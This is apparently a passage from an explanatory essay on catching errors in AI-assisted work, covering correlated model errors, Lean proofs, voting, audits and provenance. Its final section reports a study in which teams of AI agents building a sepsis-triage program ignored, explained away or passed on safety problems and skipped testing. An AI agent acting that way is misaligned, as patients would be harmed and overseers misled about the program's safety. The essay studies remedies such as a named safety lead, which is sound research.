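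Before they had AI, doctors in the Polish colonoscopy centres found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. After it arrived, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. A hospital that compared only the two later rates might reasonably not care whether its doctors could still manage alone, so the choice of baseline matters. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it doesn't show that AI made care worse. But there is also no evidence that AI made up for whatever had reduced the doctors' unaided performance.

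Van de Sande and colleagues argue that moving skills from people to AI isn't harmful in itself, and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilots. In their view, it becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is missing or misleading. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work with the AI switched off. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that plant operators take manual control for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator.

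Regular unaided work may not be enough, though. In the months after AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, and their detection rate in those examinations fell.

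## Which checks stop errors from accumulating

Suppose a batch of work contains ten errors and a reviewer catches 60% of them, leaving 4. A second check with the same catch rate leaves 1.6 on average if it works independently of the first. If it misses most of the same kinds of errors as the first reviewer, it might catch only 20% of what is left, leaving 3.2. About four checks like that in a row would match the single independent one (4 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.6).

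The weaker check can look just as good when a firm tests it alone. If it catches about five of the six errors that the reviewer finds and about one of the four that the reviewer misses, it still catches 60% overall. To learn what the check adds, the firm has to count how many of the errors the reviewer missed it catches.

The difference between 1.6 and 3.2 comes from correlated errors, where two reviewers or models tend to make mistakes on the same items.

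### How often models make the same mistakes

A second AI system is usually the cheapest way to check an AI system's work, but it can make the same mistakes. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

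At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but if each question had four options, random guessing would produce about the same result (1 − 0.75^15 = 98.7%). The figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the models have collective knowledge that voting fails to use. The comparison with the best model also slightly understates the value of voting, because a user has to know in advance which model is best.

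Models can be expected to agree on some wrong answers, since there are only a few wrong options and some are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They scored the shared wrong answers of all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks, using a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

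The researchers also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models fail together. They compressed two models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts together and measured how much space this saved, since texts that share patterns save more. After an adjustment for how often each character appears, the pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 for shared errors, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139).

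These scores probably understate the practical problem, because the correction removes agreement on wrong answers that most models tend to give, and a second model is likely to miss those errors. The link with writing patterns is also modest, so a firm choosing a second model would do better to test both models on its own work and count the errors they share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. Upgrading both the model that writes a document and the model that checks it should reduce the number of errors, but the two models' errors may also overlap more, so the checker could catch a smaller share of them.

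Correlation also limits the value of averaging several models' estimates. If n estimates have equally large errors, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then:

variance of the average's error = variance of one estimate's error × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts reduces the error variance by only 15%. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2 the reduction would be 53%. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is approximate.

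As second checkers, people have an advantage over models because they are less likely to repeat a model's mistakes. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between mistakes was 0.41 for a person and a model, and 0.60 for two models (Claude Sonnet and Gemini). Combining people with one model would have raised accuracy from about 65% to 78% if someone could always tell which of the two answers to trust.

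Shi and colleagues tested rules for deciding when to use the human answer, across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below always using whichever source was better overall. Disagreement between a person and a model is a useful sign that something needs another look, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

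### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a check can avoid most of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of whether an argument looks right. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians most often use a program called Lean for this. An author writes the theorem and its proof as computer code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows. Lean applies the same check whether the author is an expert, a student or an AI system.

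On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI then found a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, so it withdrew all three.

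According to Xena's mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. On its own, this is weak evidence for Lean, because the withdrawals came from a single error that had a better than even chance of occurring in the 55% of manuscripts without code. The stronger reason for confidence is that Lean rejects a proof with a wrong sign at a step that matters.

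Lean can't confirm that the formal statement is the one the author meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers and forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would show up when the proof failed. A statement that is true but isn't the one intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. In the clothing-shop example, a programmer could formally prove that the code adds up every amount in the payment file, but the shop would still count refunds as sales.

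A proof may also cover less than a reader assumes. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but readers who see that a paper comes with Lean code may wrongly assume that Lean has checked its main result.

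An expert can often read the statement quickly, but not always. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's standard library. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Reviewing the statement and its definitions is much less work than checking the whole proof, but it still takes expertise.

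The checker can contain errors too. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe a fault, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have this fault, but it had an unrelated one, and a researcher showed that a single proof could exploit both. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger both faults, so running two separately written checkers is good protection against subtle errors.

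AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long. Xena reports that an attempt to check it ran out of memory, and that checking it required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

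Most professional work is hard to verify formally because no formal statement captures requirements such as "this note records what the patient said" or "this contract protects the client". Some parts can still have exact rules, for example that a quotation must appear in the source file or that a total must equal the sum of its lines. Ordinary software can check these rules easily, and the assistant for the Los Angeles court checked quotations this way.

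### Voting over small steps

Work without a formal proof can sometimes use voting instead. If three copies of a model each get a step wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

At that rate, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right about 97% of the time, compared with 37% for a single copy. This takes three times as many model calls.

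Correlated errors quickly reduce this benefit. Suppose a fifth of each copy's mistakes are on steps that all three copies get wrong. The majority is then wrong on about 0.22% of steps, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error falls to about 80%. Adding more copies barely helps, because they would all make the shared mistakes.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, handled one move. The model received a strategy, the position of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

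The system kept asking for answers until one was ahead of every other by three votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer wins with a required lead of k is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The table applies this to a model that is 99% accurate on each step.

| Required lead (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
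|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 98.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so very long chains need only slightly larger leads. A lead of four takes just over four votes per step on average. GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99% accurate on this task, and with a lead of three it completed the whole puzzle without an error.

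This depended on the errors being nearly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. By the rule of three, the rate of shared errors could still be as high as 0.03%, or more than 300 steps in the full puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues did find more shared errors than chance would predict, especially in long answers and answers in the wrong format, so they discarded such answers instead of repairing them. Even with this filter, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

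Most expert work is harder to split into steps like these. Every Hanoi step has one right answer, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches, but two good paragraphs of legal advice may not share a sentence. Each Hanoi step also needs only a few facts, whereas a clause in a contract may depend on a definition 40 pages earlier. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and the division into steps, which are often the hardest parts of professional work. If the strategy had been wrong, the copies would probably have agreed on the wrong moves, and voting wouldn't have caught the error.

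In the MBABench-2.0 spreadsheet tests, most failures by the stronger agents came from misreading the task or poor judgement. Copies of the same model may well all misread an ambiguous instruction the same way, and voting would then miss the error. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. Such a program can often also do office tasks that break down into steps this simple, so voting is most useful for small judgements that ordinary software can't make, such as reading a date from a scanned form.

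### Helping people catch more errors

Where neither proofs nor votes are practical, a firm has to rely on people, and it can try to direct their attention. In 2026, a follow-up to the trial of AI-trained physicians tested two aids with 72 physicians: a set of cues about the AI's accuracy and a traffic-light signal. Together they produced a gain of 7.6 percentage points. In the original trial, errors planted in the AI's advice had lowered diagnostic scores by 14 points, so the aids may recover about half of that kind of loss, though this is a rough comparison between separate trials.

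Such signals are easy to show, but physicians can end up catching fewer errors if the signals miss too many. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and physicians normally catch 8 of them. With a traffic light, they catch 80% of the wrong recommendations marked red but stop checking the ones marked green. If the light turns red for 16 of the errors, they catch about 13. If it turns red for only 8, they catch about 6, fewer than without the light. In this example, the light has to flag more than half of the errors to help. A light controlled by a similar model might flag too few, because it would tend to show green for the mistakes that both models make.

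Reviewers can also record their own answer before they see the AI's. This makes their judgement more independent, and in the teaching-video experiment by Dong and colleagues it mostly kept planted errors out of the experts' scores. However, the expert then does much of the work that AI was supposed to save. A quicker option is to record only the most important conclusion, such as the main diagnosis or a rough estimate of the total, before opening the draft. This will expose an error in that conclusion but not in other details of the draft.

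Zhu and colleagues required a similar commitment in their social science experiment. People had to approve the research question and the method before they saw any results, so they couldn't choose a method based on whether they liked its answer. Together, these decisions and fixed software helped most with the least familiar data, a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where the share of studies with critical failures fell from 88% to 16%.

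It was less effective against weak reasoning about cause and effect. Reviewers still judged the method not credible in 35% of the controlled studies, compared with 69% of the others. People could also withhold approval from a flawed study, so part of the improvement may come from stopping bad work rather than producing good work. Stopping bad work is still useful, but a firm has to pay for the abandoned studies.

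A firm can plant known errors to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, which none of these measures shows. If reviewers find 20 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 40%. If they also find 8 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 20 real errors in total (8 / 0.4), and about 12 got through. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, so between about 7 and 23 real errors could have got through.

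The estimate depends on which errors are planted. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of defects that people fixed varied widely between tasks, so a firm could change its estimate greatly by choosing easier or harder errors. Copying real errors that caused trouble in the past is the safest choice, although it leaves out the kinds that nobody has noticed.

Reviewers also tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so planting errors may improve reviewing for as long as it continues. A short test could therefore make normal reviewing look better than it is. The firm also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before the documents go out.

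### Audits, sources and restore points

A sampling audit measures how many errors get past the normal review, and it does so without adding errors to the documents. After that review, an expert picks finished documents at random and checks them thoroughly against the original material. If 0.8% of released documents contain errors, a sample of 100 has a 55% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 91% chance. These figures assume that the auditor notices every error.

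Audits work best against mistakes that recur. The clothing shop's refund error is a single misunderstanding that affects every month and nearly every product, so a careful check of one month would expose it. Audits are poor protection against rare disasters. In the earlier example, one document in about 8,300 led to a $5 million loss, and an audit of 300 documents would have less than a 4% chance of including it. Auditors also shouldn't see the first reviewer's verdict, because it could anchor their own.

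When an audit finds an error, someone has to work out where it came from and what else it affected. This is much easier if the firm records each figure's source, known as its provenance. For the shop's net sales of $115,000, the record would list the payment files and the code version that produced the total. An auditor could check those files directly, and a programmer could find every report and order that used the total.

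Wang and colleagues judged which controls could have caught the errors in their 95 failed agent runs. Most of the errors were within reach of one or more of the following:

- provenance for stored facts
- an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored
- conditions for success fixed before work begins
- fresh checks of the agent's beliefs against the files or services it is working on

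Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the results show where a control could have worked but not how often it would have. The independent judge needs to differ from the agents, or it may dismiss the same evidence they did.

Keeping sources takes some storage and effort, and more effort if people have to add them by hand. It can also create false confidence, because a link shows where a figure came from but not whether the source is correct or supports the claim. In Amazon's account of its retail incident, the AI tool's advice had a source, but it was an outdated wiki page. Recording the date of each source would help, but only if someone checks the date.

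Restore points are saved copies that let people or agents return to an earlier state. They are easy to keep for documents and code, but they help only if at least one copy is older than the error. If the clothing shop keeps nightly copies for 30 days and discovers its refund error after three months, every copy will contain the error. The shop should keep some copies much longer, along with the original payment files.

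Restoring an old copy also discards the correct work done since then, unless provenance records show which later results are safe to keep. Together, these records and restore points can raise r, the chance per step that a contaminated task recovers, but only after someone notices the problem.

### Someone responsible for the whole

Checks can also fail because each person or agent examines only their own part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this with teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

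The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could meet both goals in the instructions. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445.

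Teams tended to choose less safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so a team's behaviour on one task is a poor predictor of its behaviour on another.

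Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group does less because the problem seems to be someone else's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for dangerous results. When they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to others.

Several common remedies didn't work reliably. The researchers tried a group chat, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety, and review by other coding agents, by dedicated reviewers and by the manager, along with a safety-focused version of each kind of review.

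The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to name one of the eight coding agents as safety lead. The lead had to make sure the finished program met those requirements and could change any file to do so. With every model, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent, and it helped in the worst runs as well as on average. On the sepsis task, naming a lead without writing the document helped less consistently, and the document alone achieved little.

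The experiment studied choices between conflicting goals rather than honest mistakes, and all five models were Claude models. Higher safety scores also came with higher costs, so the result doesn't show that the lead improved the program in every respect. But the same gap in responsibility can let subtle errors through. For example, reviewing the forecasting program and the purchase order separately would not reveal the clothing shop's refund error.

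Appointing a safety lead adds little expense because the role goes to an existing team member, but that person needs time away from other work. The main weakness is that colleagues may check less carefully once safety is officially someone else's job, so errors the lead tends to miss may go unnoticed.
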